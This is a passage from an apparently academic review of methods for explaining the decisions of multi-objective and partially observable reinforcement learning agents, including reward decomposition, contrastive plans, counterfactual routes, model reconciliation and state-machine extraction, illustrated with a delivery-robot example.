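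The bars did not help people predict what the agent would do. No group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decision points, the people given both explanations did worst and those given neither did best. The people given both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

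A likely reason is that each chart covers one situation, while predicting the agent's behavior requires knowing how the values change between situations. A chart of the delivery robot's detour at p = 0.69 shows that collisions outweighed time, but not that the robot would switch to the corridor if p fell below 0.3, which someone predicting its next trip would need to know.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two objectives an agent puts first, a question that suits the charts better. They ran one study with a driving game (127 people) and another with Pacman (159 people). Some participants saw situations picked at random, and others saw situations in which the agent's choice made a large difference. Half of the conditions added reward bars. In both games, people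 who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities significantly more often.

Priorities that were close in value remained difficult to tell apart. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pacman agent valued eating ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. The table shows the share of correct answers about these two agents.

| What participants saw | Driving agent | Pacman agent |
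|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Important situations | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random situations with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important situations with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Participants could name either objective or say that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would give a score of about 0.33. Even with the bars, nobody did better than that on the Pacman agent. In the driving study, the bars also didn't make participants more confident.

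The driving results are the stronger evidence because the researchers had set the rewards, which gave them an independent answer to check participants' answers against. In Pacman, they could not infer an agent's priorities from its weights. For example, an agent with equal weights concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, even though each one earns the least. The researchers instead worked out each agent's priorities by watching it play and looking at its Q-values, which are the same numbers that the bars display, so a participant who just picked the tallest bar would often agree with them. They also trained the agents with HRA, so the bars may not have accurately shown what the agents would go on to achieve. Participants who got bars saw still images while the others saw short videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

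### Contrasting whole plans

Reward bars compare single actions, but a person waiting for a package may care more about the whole trip. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a robot's plan by contrasting it with other plans that it could reasonably have chosen. Their robot also delivers packages in a building, and it tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. It knows the map and how dense the obstacles are, so its explanations don't have to mention a belief. They take four steps:

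1. Calculate what the chosen plan is expected to achieve on each objective.
2. For each objective, look for a Pareto-optimal plan that does better on it. If there is none, report that the chosen plan is already the best possible on that objective.
3. State how much the other plan would gain and what it would lose.
4. Say that the gain was not worth the loss.

For the delivery robot's detour after a "crowded" reading, the explanation would be: "I could save 6 minutes by taking the corridor instead. However, this would add 0.35 expected collisions. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions."

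The second step is a constrained optimisation. To find a plan that does better on objective i, the program sets a limit θᵢ below the chosen plan's score and accepts only plans that stay within it:

Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) qᵢ(s, a) ≤ θᵢ

Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times the plan takes action a in state s, and qᵢ(s, a) is the amount each one adds to objective i. The left side is therefore the plan's expected total for objective i, such as its expected number of collisions. The program's solution is the plan that satisfies the limit with the lowest weighted cost on the other objectives. Objective i also keeps a small weight, so that the solution includes any improvement in it that doesn't worsen the others. Further constraints rule out plans that choose actions at random, which are hard to describe and make little sense for a trip that happens once.

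The limit also affects how much a listener learns. Suppose the delivery robot takes the corridor at p = 0.2, and the building has the third route, which takes 8 minutes with 0.09 expected collisions.

| Required reduction in expected collisions | Plan found | Gain | Loss | What the refusal implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.01 | Third route | 0.01 fewer collisions | 4 more minutes | w is below 400 |
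| At least 0.05 | Detour | 0.1 fewer collisions | 6 more minutes | w is below 60 |

Both explanations would be true, but the second narrows down the robot's weight much more. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that requiring only a very small improvement can produce alternatives too similar to the original plan to be helpful. They suggest asking for a large improvement and, if no plan achieves it, accepting a smaller one at a penalty. The earlier explanation for the detour implies that w is above about 17, so a listener who had also heard that one would know that w is between about 17 and 60. The listener can work this out because the explanation gives minutes and collisions in their natural units instead of converting one into the other.

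The third route also shows an advantage of using a constraint. No weighted sum would select that route, so a program that looked for alternatives only by varying the weights could not find it.

The words "I decided not to do that" can mislead, though, because they suggest that the robot considered the corridor and turned it down. The program finds the alternative after making the plan, and the planner may never have examined it separately. The explanation is still correct about how the robot's weights rank the two plans.

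### Whether the contrasts help people judge a plan

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each of the remaining 99 received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel, and judged whether each of three delivery plans was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios the plan was the best, and in the other half the robot had used different weights. All participants saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 also saw contrasts with one to three other plans.

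With the contrasts, the odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). When the robot's weights differed from the person's prices, the odds were 0.36 times as high as when they matched (0.19 to 0.70). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these ratios do not apply to the chances directly. The paper's statistical model implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical person and question.

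| | Without contrasts | With contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's weights match the person's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's weights differ | 44% | 75% |

Without contrasts, people were slightly worse than chance at recognising a plan that did not suit them. They had the plan's scores, but to reject it they had to think of a better route themselves. Many probably accepted the plan because they could not think of one. A contrast gives them an alternative route, so they only have to check how much worse it does on other objectives.

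People were no less confident when the weights differed (p = 0.89), so they did not realize they were making more mistakes. The contrasts raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The study is good evidence that showing alternatives helps people detect a mismatch, but real users rarely have a list of what each objective is worth to them. Someone who has never thought about how many minutes a collision is worth may find it much harder to judge the same contrast. With three or more objectives, the method may also never show a person the plan they would like best. When it searches for a plan with fewer collisions, it trades time against intrusiveness using the robot's weights, which may differ from the person's.

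### Tracing a learned trade-off to behaviour

Sukkerd and colleagues' method needs a model of the world in which to search for alternatives. Some robots instead have a neural network that takes the preference weights as an input, such as (0.5, 0.5) for equal importance, and produces movements directly. An engineer can see the weights but not how the network acts on them. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the habits of movement that produce each trade-off:

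1. Record the trained robot at one setting of the weights, for 25 episodes of up to 500 time steps.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces together.
3. Train a new policy to imitate all the recordings.
4. For each group, train another policy on the recordings without that group.
5. Compare the scores of each of these policies with those of the policy trained on everything.

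If leaving out a group improves one objective and harms another, the movements in that group probably helped set the balance between them. If every score drops, the group may have been useful for every objective, or the new policy may have had too little data to learn from.

TREX was tested on three simulated robots. One of them, HalfCheetah, is a two-legged running robot that has to be fast and save energy. The table shows its results when these two objectives have equal weights.

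| Recordings used | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

The researchers then looked at the movements themselves. In group 0 the robot takes short, slow hops, which fits the finding that it runs faster and uses more energy without them. In group 2 it takes long, quick strides, which also fits. The researchers describe group 1 the same way as group 2, but leaving it out made the robot faster, so hops and strides explain the results for only two of the three groups.

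The results were weaker when speed had three times the weight of energy. Leaving out any one of HalfCheetah's six groups changed neither score by more than 5%, so TREX could not identify which movements produced that trade-off. The second robot, Ant, has to cover distance in two directions. When one direction had three times the weight of the other, leaving out one group cut the distance in the favoured direction by 61% and in the other by 15%. The movements in that group were fast and tended towards the favoured direction.

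TREX explains policies that imitate the robot, and the imitation can be poor. For the third robot, Swimmer, the imitating policy scored 36% higher than the original on the first objective when energy had three times the weight. Leaving out a group never changed that score by more than 28%, so the imitation error was larger than any of the effects being measured. The tables also give only one figure for each policy, with no range across repeated training runs, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

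Rajapakse and colleagues combine the changes in the two objectives into a single influence score, |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR²|, where ΔR is the relative drop in an objective's score. The published scores omit the weights for HalfCheetah but include them for the other two robots. HalfCheetah's highest score is 0.488, but it would be 0.244 with the weights. The scores can therefore rank groups for one robot at one setting, but they are not comparable between robots.

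For the delivery robot, TREX could show that slowing down near doors increases travel time but prevents collisions. It would not explain why the robot slowed down at a particular door.

### When the exchange rate is not constant

Reward decomposition adds up a value for each reward component, Sukkerd and colleagues' planner minimises a weighted sum, and TREX multiplies each change by a weight. All three treat a minute as always worth the same number of collisions, which often doesn't match people's preferences.

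Suppose the package has to arrive within 12 minutes. Arriving early has no benefit, and arriving late is worse than any risk of collision in the corridor. If the robot reaches the junction after 1 minute, it can take the 10-minute detour and still be on time. If it reaches the junction after 3 minutes, it has to take the corridor. Its belief and available routes are the same in both cases, but it acts differently because of the time it has already spent. Hayes and colleagues give the general reason that the utility of a total equals the utility of the past plus the utility of the future only if utility is linear. A chart that compares only the remainder of each route would show a 6-minute difference in both cases and could not explain why the robot chose different routes.

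Averages can also hide the reason for a choice when each outcome matters on its own, as it does for a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer fines every late arrival. Suppose the train always takes 30 minutes, while driving takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth. If the commuter has 40 minutes to get to work, the train is the better choice, although driving is 6 minutes faster on average. An explanation of that choice has to mention the 10% chance of being late when driving.

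Weighted sums can still describe the commuter's preference well if late arrivals are counted as a separate objective, with a constant weight on each one. Sukkerd and colleagues already count collisions this way. This works whenever designers know which events matter and let the agent keep track of what it needs to predict them, such as the time already spent. But designers may learn what matters too late. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, an agent controls a city's traffic with pollution as a single objective, and a map later reveals high levels around a school. A chart with one bar for pollution could not have shown this, and the designers would have to split the objective in two and plan again.

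Even when a weighted sum is right, it is hard to predict outcomes from the weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for a power station's output won't necessarily double the output. At p = 0.2, raising the delivery robot's w from 40 to 59 doesn't change its route, but raising it to 61 makes the robot take the detour. People also change their minds about what matters, so an explanation of last month's trip should use last month's weights.

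### Options that no exchange rate ranks

Non-linear preferences still rank every pair of options, but Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that some pairs cannot be ranked. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Neither option seems better to him, but they don't seem equally good either.

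Philosophers test for this by making one option slightly better. If the two options were exactly equal, that improvement should settle the choice. The student would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the war, so his options are not equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang stresses that missing information does not cause the difficulty, since the student could know exactly what each choice would lead to and still have no preference. A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, even if nobody can tell which.

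A weighted sum cannot identify hard choices because it gives every option a number, so any two options must come out as better, worse or equal. A Pareto front does not distinguish hard choices from other choices either. Two options can both be Pareto-optimal when one is clearly preferable, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake, or when they are exactly equal in value, like two baskets of apples and oranges that a shopper would be equally happy to take.

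In an explanation, a phrase like "not worth the extra collisions" suggests that someone has judged what a collision is worth. Wang notes that engineers set the weights in self-driving cars by running test scenarios and looking for values that work reliably. Nobody claims that those weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. If engineers chose the delivery robot's w = 40 the same way, the robot's explanation is faithful to the program, but it should add that they chose 40 because it worked.

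Organ allocation shows how an explanation can separate the reasons for a decision from the reasons for the rule behind it. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances that each would produce. They removed the dominated rules and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The rule policymakers choose ranks all the patients for each liver, so it can be used to explain exactly why a patient came first, but only the policymakers can explain why they chose that rule.

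Wang also suggests how an agent could recognise a hard choice. The agent would have several sets of weights, each a permissible way to make the trade-off, and would prefer an option only if it was better under all of them. Suppose the building's manager thinks that any w from 30 to 90 would be reasonable. At p = 0.2, the corridor costs 7 at the low end of this range and 13 at the high end, compared with 10 for the detour, so the better route depends on the weight. It would still depend on the weight if the detour became half a minute shorter, as the small improvement test requires. With a single weight of 60, by contrast, the original routes would be equal, so the shortened detour would be better. After a "crowded" reading, the detour is better under every weight in the range, and after a "clear" one the corridor is, so the agent can choose a route for that trip without settling how much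 weight to give a collision.

Wang has not built or tested such an agent. The proposal also requires someone to decide that 30 is a permissible weight and 29 is not, and that boundary may be as hard to justify as a single number. The agent's behaviour also wouldn't show why it has a range. An engineer might have given it the same range because the manager has a definite exchange rate that nobody has asked about yet. In that case the agent should explain that it doesn't know the rate, and the manager can supply it. If there is no correct rate, the manager can't supply one and has to make a decision instead.

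Sometimes nobody is available to decide, or there is no time, as in traffic. The robot could then pick a route at random. Wang considers this fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the student's. The robot should explain that reasonable weights favoured different routes and that it chose at random, and it should not claim that one route was worth more than the other.

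## Comparing the agent's choice with a user's alternative

In Sukkerd and colleagues' method, the program chooses the alternative plan. But a person puzzled by a detour often has an alternative in mind, such as the corridor, and wants to know what was wrong with it. If the agent has a limited view of its environment, the answer has to cover both what it predicted would happen on each route and how much weight it gave those outcomes, and the user may disagree with either.

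### What an expected outcome hides

As with the delivery robot's 0.35 collisions, an expected number of collisions does not reveal how likely a crowd is. Robot A (p = 0.2, w = 80) expects 0.1 collisions in the corridor because there is a 20% chance of a crowd. It would expect the same number, and still take the detour, if a crowd were certainly there but caused only 0.1 collisions on average. A user who wants fewer detours needs to know which case applies, because finding out whether there is a crowd is worth up to 4.8 minutes in the first case and nothing in the second, where the crowd's presence is already certain. If a robot made ten trips a day down the corridor, with at most one collision per trip and any crowd staying all day, there would be at least one collision on about 20% of days in the first case and 65% in the second.

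An average also hides how bad the bad outcomes are. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that an outcome adds as much to an expected value as another that is half as likely and twice as large. Some risk-averse people care about the difference. *TAP* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can act directly, with a 10% chance of losing 1.5 units of reward, or check first, which costs 0.3 units. Acting directly loses only 0.15 on average, so an agent that maximises the average does that. But for the risk-averse user in the example, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of

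½ ln(0.9 + 0.1e^(2 × 1.5)) ≈ 0.53

where the 2 measures how strongly the user dislikes risk. This user would rather check, and hearing that acting directly had the better expected outcome would not answer their objection.

Totals also conceal timing. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, divide an action's value into the outcome expected at each time step h:

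Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Oₕ(s, a)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Oₕ can be a reward or the probability of an event. The user can compare this series with the one for another action. If crowds gather at a doorway in the third minute of the corridor route, Robot A's 0.1 collisions are split by minute into 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. But the series would be the same for a crowd that was certainly there, because the method divides the total by time and not by hidden state.

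Ruggeri and colleagues criticise an earlier method, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), for comparing only the most likely future under each plan. In robot A's case, the corridor is most likely clear, so the method would compare 4 minutes through the corridor with 10 minutes by the detour, with no collisions on either route, and the detour would look like a mistake. A better report for A would be "There is a 20% chance of a crowd, and I expect 0.5 collisions if there is one and none if there isn't."

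### A route drawn by the user

Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, let the user propose the alternative. Their robot searches a grid for a missing person who could be in any cell. It gets noisy readings when it is within one cell of the person, and its battery is limited. It also earns small rewards for visiting places that a human rescuer has marked. After the search, the rescuer can draw a different route, and the program compares the two:

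1. It turns the drawing into a fixed list of moves.
2. It calculates the expected features of that list and of the robot's own policy, where a feature is anything that counts towards the reward, such as finding the person.
3. It reports the differences along with the weight of each feature.

The expected features μ follow from the belief b:

μ(b) = φ(b, a) + γ E[μ(b′)]

Here φ(b, a) is the probability of each feature at the current step, and b′ is the next belief. Multiplying μ by the weights gives the value of the plan. A user can therefore see how often an event is likely to happen separately from how much it counts. For the corridor, Robot A's report would show 0.1 collisions, each counted as 80 minutes, and Robot B's would show 0.4, each counted as 20 minutes.

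In the first case study, the robot finds the person in a far corner. The rescuer, who now knows where the person was, asks why the robot didn't go straight to a marked cell and then to that corner. The table gives each plan's expected features, the values they imply, and the plan's score when the person is in that corner.

| | Robot's policy | Drawn route |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the person (weight 500) | 0.731 | 0.296 |
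| Visiting the marked cell (weight 3) | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| Expected value | 365.6 | 150.1 |
| Score with the person in that corner | 270 | 334 |

The drawn route would have been faster this time because the rescuer drew it with knowledge the robot lacked. Averaged over all the places where the person could have been, it does much worse than the robot's route. Reporting both results therefore answers a complaint made in hindsight.

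Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the rescuer that the robot's policy finds the person "about twice as often". But the features are discounted, so they reflect how soon things happen as well as how often. The published numbers fit a grid of 25 cells and a discount of 5% per move. If that is right, the drawn route covers nine cells and finds the person 36% of the time, or 0.296 after discounting. The robot's policy would then succeed between 73% and 100% of the time, which is 2 to 2.8 times as often as the drawn route.

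In the second case study, the rescuer asks why the robot skipped the most valuable marked cell. The robot did not have enough battery to reach it, so both plans score zero for that cell. A comparison can therefore also clear up a misunderstanding about what is possible, unrelated to beliefs about the person's location or to weights. The paper leaves translating features into sentences to future work and reports no user study.

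### Fixed routes and plans that react

The comparison is unfair to the user in one respect, because the robot's policy responds to its readings while the route the user draws is a fixed list of moves. In the first case study, the route ends at the corner even if nobody is there and the battery has plenty of charge left, whereas a real rescuer would keep looking. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that people probably change their plans when they learn something new, and that a better method would allow for this.

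Suppose Robot A uses its one-minute scanner, gets a false "crowded" reading and takes the detour. The customer asks why it didn't just use the corridor. Always taking the corridor would average 12 minutes, compared with 7.36 for A's policy of scanning first, so the program would report that the customer's idea is 4.64 minutes worse. Only 2 of those minutes come from the difference between the corridor and the detour, and the other 2.64 come from A's ability to react to the scan. If the customer meant "take the corridor unless the scanner detects a crowd", their plan is the same as A's, so the difference is zero and the helpful answer is that the scanner can give false alarms.

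One remedy is to let the alternative react as well. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the simulated agent takes the user's proposed actions and then returns to its own policy. This is fairer, but the agent's later choices still depend on its own weights, which the user may not share. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model turns the user's description of a policy into code, such as a controller that switches between two settings depending on the state. The same approach could handle the customer's rule about the scanner, but the customer would have to check that the code matched what they meant.

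### Working back to the user's weights

A comparison of outcomes doesn't identify why the user preferred something else. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a family of methods called model reconciliation, which try to correct a user's misunderstanding of the task or the robot. In their 2023 paper, Kraske and colleagues do this for the weights. The user proposes a different action, and the program looks for the smallest change to the agent's weights φ that would make it at least as good as the agent's action:

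minimise ‖φ′ − φ‖₁ subject to Q_φ′(b, user's action) ≥ Q_φ′(b, agent's action)

The first expression adds up the sizes of the changes. Q_φ′ is the value of an action under the new weights φ′, none of which can be negative, and b is the agent's current belief. The program estimates the values by tree search, which simulates branching futures from that belief, so it can handle problems with too many states to solve in advance. It finds the weights by trying random sets and gradually concentrating on the best ones.

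The paper's example is a company with two repair workers and three locations, all with faulty heating or cooling. The penalty for leaving a fault too long is 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. The algorithm sends both workers to location 1, while the user would send one to location 1 and the other to location 2. The program finds that the user's choice would make sense if the weight on location 1's penalty fell from 1 to 0.68 and the other weights barely changed. It can then report that the user seems to give location 1's penalty only about 70% of the weight that the algorithm gives it. If the user had forgotten that location 1 has a higher penalty, this reminder could resolve the disagreement.

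Many weights would explain the user's choice, and the program picks the one closest to its own. For example, if a user would take the corridor where Robot A takes the detour, the program would reduce w from 80 to 60, the first value at which the corridor is as good as the detour. It would choose 60 even if the user's actual w were 5.

### When the disagreement is about beliefs

A more serious problem is that the program evaluates the user's action with the agent's belief. Suppose the user agrees that w = 80 but has just walked past the corridor and thinks there is only a 5% chance of a crowd. For this user, the corridor's expected cost is 4 + 0.5 × 80 × 0.05 = 6, so it is clearly the better route. The program, still using p = 0.2, would tell the user, "You seem to value a collision at 75% of what I do." That is false, and it directs the conversation towards how bad a collision is, when the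 robot could have learned something about the crowd.

Kraske and colleagues mention correcting the robot's weights as a possible use of the method, but correcting them in this way would be worse. With w = 60, the robot would enter the corridor whenever the chance of a crowd was below 20%, even though any chance above 15% is too risky by the user's own weights.

The repair example has the same weakness. A single visit doesn't always fix a fault, which is a reason to send both workers to the most important location. A user who thought one visit was always enough would see no point in sending two, even with the same weights.

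*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observed decision limits the decision-maker's possible rewards if the observer knows the belief behind it. With the user's belief of 5%, choosing the corridor implies only that w is below 240, which is consistent with w = 80. With the robot's belief of 20%, the same choice appears to imply that w is below 60. Collecting more choices doesn't necessarily solve this. According to *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), errors in the learner's beliefs add error to the estimated reward beyond that caused by limited data.

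Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how to learn a person's goals even if their beliefs are wrong. In their example, someone wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly and chooses between two short segments of its path. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers the segment that goes left. A program that assumed the person understood the grid would infer that they saw something valuable on the left.

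To avoid this, Marklund and Van Roy score each piece of movement as

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

where r is the reward along the way and V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come from the final state s_T. The program fits both r and V to the person's choices. The false belief then affects V, leaving r to describe what the person wants. They prove that this recovers the person's preferences under two assumptions, one of which is that the person's choices fit some consistent picture of how the future will unfold. The proof is for movements between visible states, so it doesn't directly cover a belief about a hidden crowd.

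For the delivery robot, we can ask a user to compare finished trips, so that their answer doesn't depend on their beliefs about the crowd. A user who prefers a 70-minute trip without a collision to a 4-minute trip with one must consider a collision worse than 66 extra minutes of travel. If they would still take the corridor, they must put the chance of a crowd below about 18%. The robot's estimate is 20%, so the user and the robot disagree at least partly about how likely a crowd is.

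### Questioning a simulator

Both methods need a user with an alternative in mind. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have a language model propose the alternatives. Their system, AXIS, answers questions about simulated driving, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" The language model receives a text description of what that vehicle observed. It then has up to ten rounds in which to send the simulator one query at a time:

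- "add" puts another vehicle on the road
- "remove" takes a vehicle away from the start of the simulation
- "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a manoeuvre at a given time
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing

After an "add", "remove" or "whatif" query, the simulator runs the changed scene to its end. It returns the vehicles' movements and the queried vehicle's rewards, split into components such as travel time. The model drafts an explanation after each round and writes a final one at the end. This approach comes from research finding that people tend to cite something as the cause of an event if, in similar imagined situations, the event usually happens with it and not without it.

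In one scenario, a car cuts in front of vehicle 0 and brakes, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 explained that the other car had created space by moving over. With AXIS, it correctly explained that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid the other car and keep up its speed.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with 22 questions about ten scenarios. Five scenarios involved normal driving, two included another driver who behaved irrationally, and three had a vehicle hidden from view. Five language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, explained each scenario with and without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched an expert's account, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. The first figure in each cell is without the simulator and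 the second is with AXIS.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of manoeuvres. AXIS raised correctness for every model by at least 7%. It improved goal prediction for four models, but predictions of the next manoeuvre got worse for three. With only 22 questions, three answers make a difference of 14 percentage points.

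The reported gains in correctness are probably overstated, because the researchers reported the best round for AXIS, which they chose partly by a correctness score that a user would not have. They also ran no study with people, and they note that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may not want.

In a 2025 version of the paper, Gyevnár and colleagues report the average over all rounds for each scenario, which avoids this selection. If each model on each scenario counts as one case, AXIS raised correctness in 18 of 25 cases with normal driving, but in only 4 of 10 with an irrational driver and 5 of 15 with a hidden vehicle. Each case is based on one to three questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

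This matches what the researchers saw in the explanations. In one hidden-vehicle scenario, a car at a junction can't see past a building. It sees another car on the main road stop, infers that something must be coming from behind the building, and gives way. Although the prompts warned the language models that there might be hidden vehicles, the models still missed this kind of reason or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. In scenarios with irrational drivers, the models never tried making another vehicle behave irrationally.

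Better language models might generate better queries, but the queries change the world and can't directly change what an agent believes about it. Suppose Robot B takes the detour because it puts the chance of a crowd in the corridor at 0.8. Removing the crowd from the simulator would not change B's route, because B has no scanner and can't see the corridor. A language model could easily conclude that B's detour had nothing to do with crowds. To avoid this mistake, it would need a query that changed B's belief or gave B a new reading.

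### What each method can clear up

| Method | What it needs | What it can clear up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual paths | The agent's POMDP and a route from the user | A judgement made in hindsight, an overlooked cost or an impossible route | The belief behind an expected outcome, and plans that react |
| Reward reconciliation | The agent's POMDP, a planner and one action from the user | A mistaken idea of the agent's weights | A disagreement about beliefs, which looks like one about weights |
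| AXIS | A simulator, the agents' policies, a language model and a question | A mistaken idea of which visible vehicle caused an action | Beliefs about what the agent can't see, and the weights behind a choice |

These differences matter when a user asks robots A and B why they didn't take the corridor. Counterfactual paths would show that the robots differ in their expected collisions and weights. Reward reconciliation would give the same answer for both, that the user seems to weigh a collision 75% as heavily as the robot does, because B's weight would have to fall from 20 to 15. If crowds occur one day in five, B's belief is wrong, and this answer would hide the error by treating the user's objection as a difference in preferences.

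The program could avoid this by also calculating the smallest change in belief that would justify the user's choice. p would have to fall to 0.15 for A and to 0.60 for B. The robot could then ask the user, "Do you think a crowd is less likely than I do, or do you mind collisions less?"

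## Recovering beliefs from learned memory

The delivery robot needs its own estimate of how likely a crowd is before it can ask whether a user's estimate is lower. Many trained agents never compute one. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. Training adjusts these updates to earn more reward, but it doesn't require any of the numbers to be the probability of a crowd. An agent built on a language model stores information about its past in text and in activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes that text. Neither kind of agent has a stored probability to put into a sentence template.

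Suppose engineers replace the robot's planner with a recurrent network and train it on thousands of trips. The robot now always takes two readings from its 90% accurate sensor before choosing a route. With a starting probability of 0.2 and w = 40, the best policy is as follows.

| Readings | How often | Correct belief | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "crowded" | 17% | 0.95 | Detour |
| One of each | 18% | 0.20 | Corridor |
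| Both "clear" | 65% | 0.003 | Corridor |

The network can learn to choose these routes without representing any of the three beliefs.

### Extracting a state machine

One way to understand a recurrent network is to replace its memory with a few distinct states that a person can draw. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Greydanus and Fern trained a recurrent agent, then inserted small networks that compressed its hidden state and its observations into a limited set of codes. They ran the agent, recorded which code followed which to build a state machine, and merged states that led to the same behaviour. For the video game Pong, a machine with three memory states and ten observations played perfectly.

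Merging makes the machine smaller but can remove the belief. In the delivery robot's machine, "one of each" and "both clear" lead to the same route, so merging would combine them into one state. An engineer who checked the corridor whenever the robot was in that state would find a crowd 4.6% of the time. That average is correct, but the chance of a crowd after mixed readings is 20%. Danesh, Koul and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021). They simplified the unmerged machine instead, in ways that kept the policy's main decision points.

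Another option is to train the agent with discrete memory from the start. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) did this on two toy problems in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*. They ran the trained agent 10,000 times and drew a graph of the pairs of observation and memory state it passed through. In one problem, the agent sees a sign at the start that shows which end of a maze has the reward, and it has to remember this until the path divides. The graph showed that the agent's two memory states recorded the sign. It also showed that the agent wasted a step at the start whenever the reward was on the right.

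In the other problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. According to the graph, the agent opens a door after hearing the tiger on the opposite side at least twice in a row. Taken literally, this rule counts repeated sounds and does not track the correct belief. After "left, right, right", the agent would open the left door, although the probability that the tiger is on the right is only 85%, and opening a door at that probability loses reward on average. Someone who assumed that the memory held the correct belief would miss this mistake.

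### Rewriting the machine as decision trees

A finite-state controller is a state machine that chooses an agent's actions. When it is in memory state n and observes z, it takes the action γ(n, z). After the next observation z′, it moves to memory state δ(n, z, z′). A drawing of the controller may have only a few circles and arrows, but each circle stands for a table of actions and each arrow for a list of observations, which can be very long.

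Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, replace these tables with trees of yes-or-no questions. Their program takes a finished controller whose observations consist of separate variables, such as "can go left". For each memory state it does the following:

1. It lists every observation with the action the controller takes, and every pair of successive observations with the next memory state.
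2. It looks for the question that best separates the different answers in each list, by minimising the total entropy −Σ p log p of the two resulting groups, where p is the share of a group with a given answer.
3. It splits each group again until every group has a single answer.

The program groups observations and doesn't merge memory states. It continues until no errors remain, so the trees give the same actions as the original controller. If the controller was extracted from a neural network, the trees are only as faithful to the network as the controller is. Azeem and colleagues tested their method on controllers from planning software, not on ones extracted from trained networks.

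In the introductory example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and sees only which directions are open, so several cells look alike. At a "yellow" cell, the mouse goes left in its first memory state and right in its second, which it enters after seeing a "green" or "white" cell. The trees therefore show that the mouse goes right at a yellow cell because of what it saw earlier. They never test whether the mouse can go up, which shows that this variable does not affect its decisions.

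On 11 benchmark problems, the trees for changing memory state had on average 13.5 times fewer nodes than the tables had rows, and the trees for choosing actions had 1.7 times fewer. On 29 other problems, the averages were 5.5 and 1.7. The reductions varied widely between problems.

| Problem | Memory states | Action table rows | Action tree nodes | Transition table rows | Transition tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
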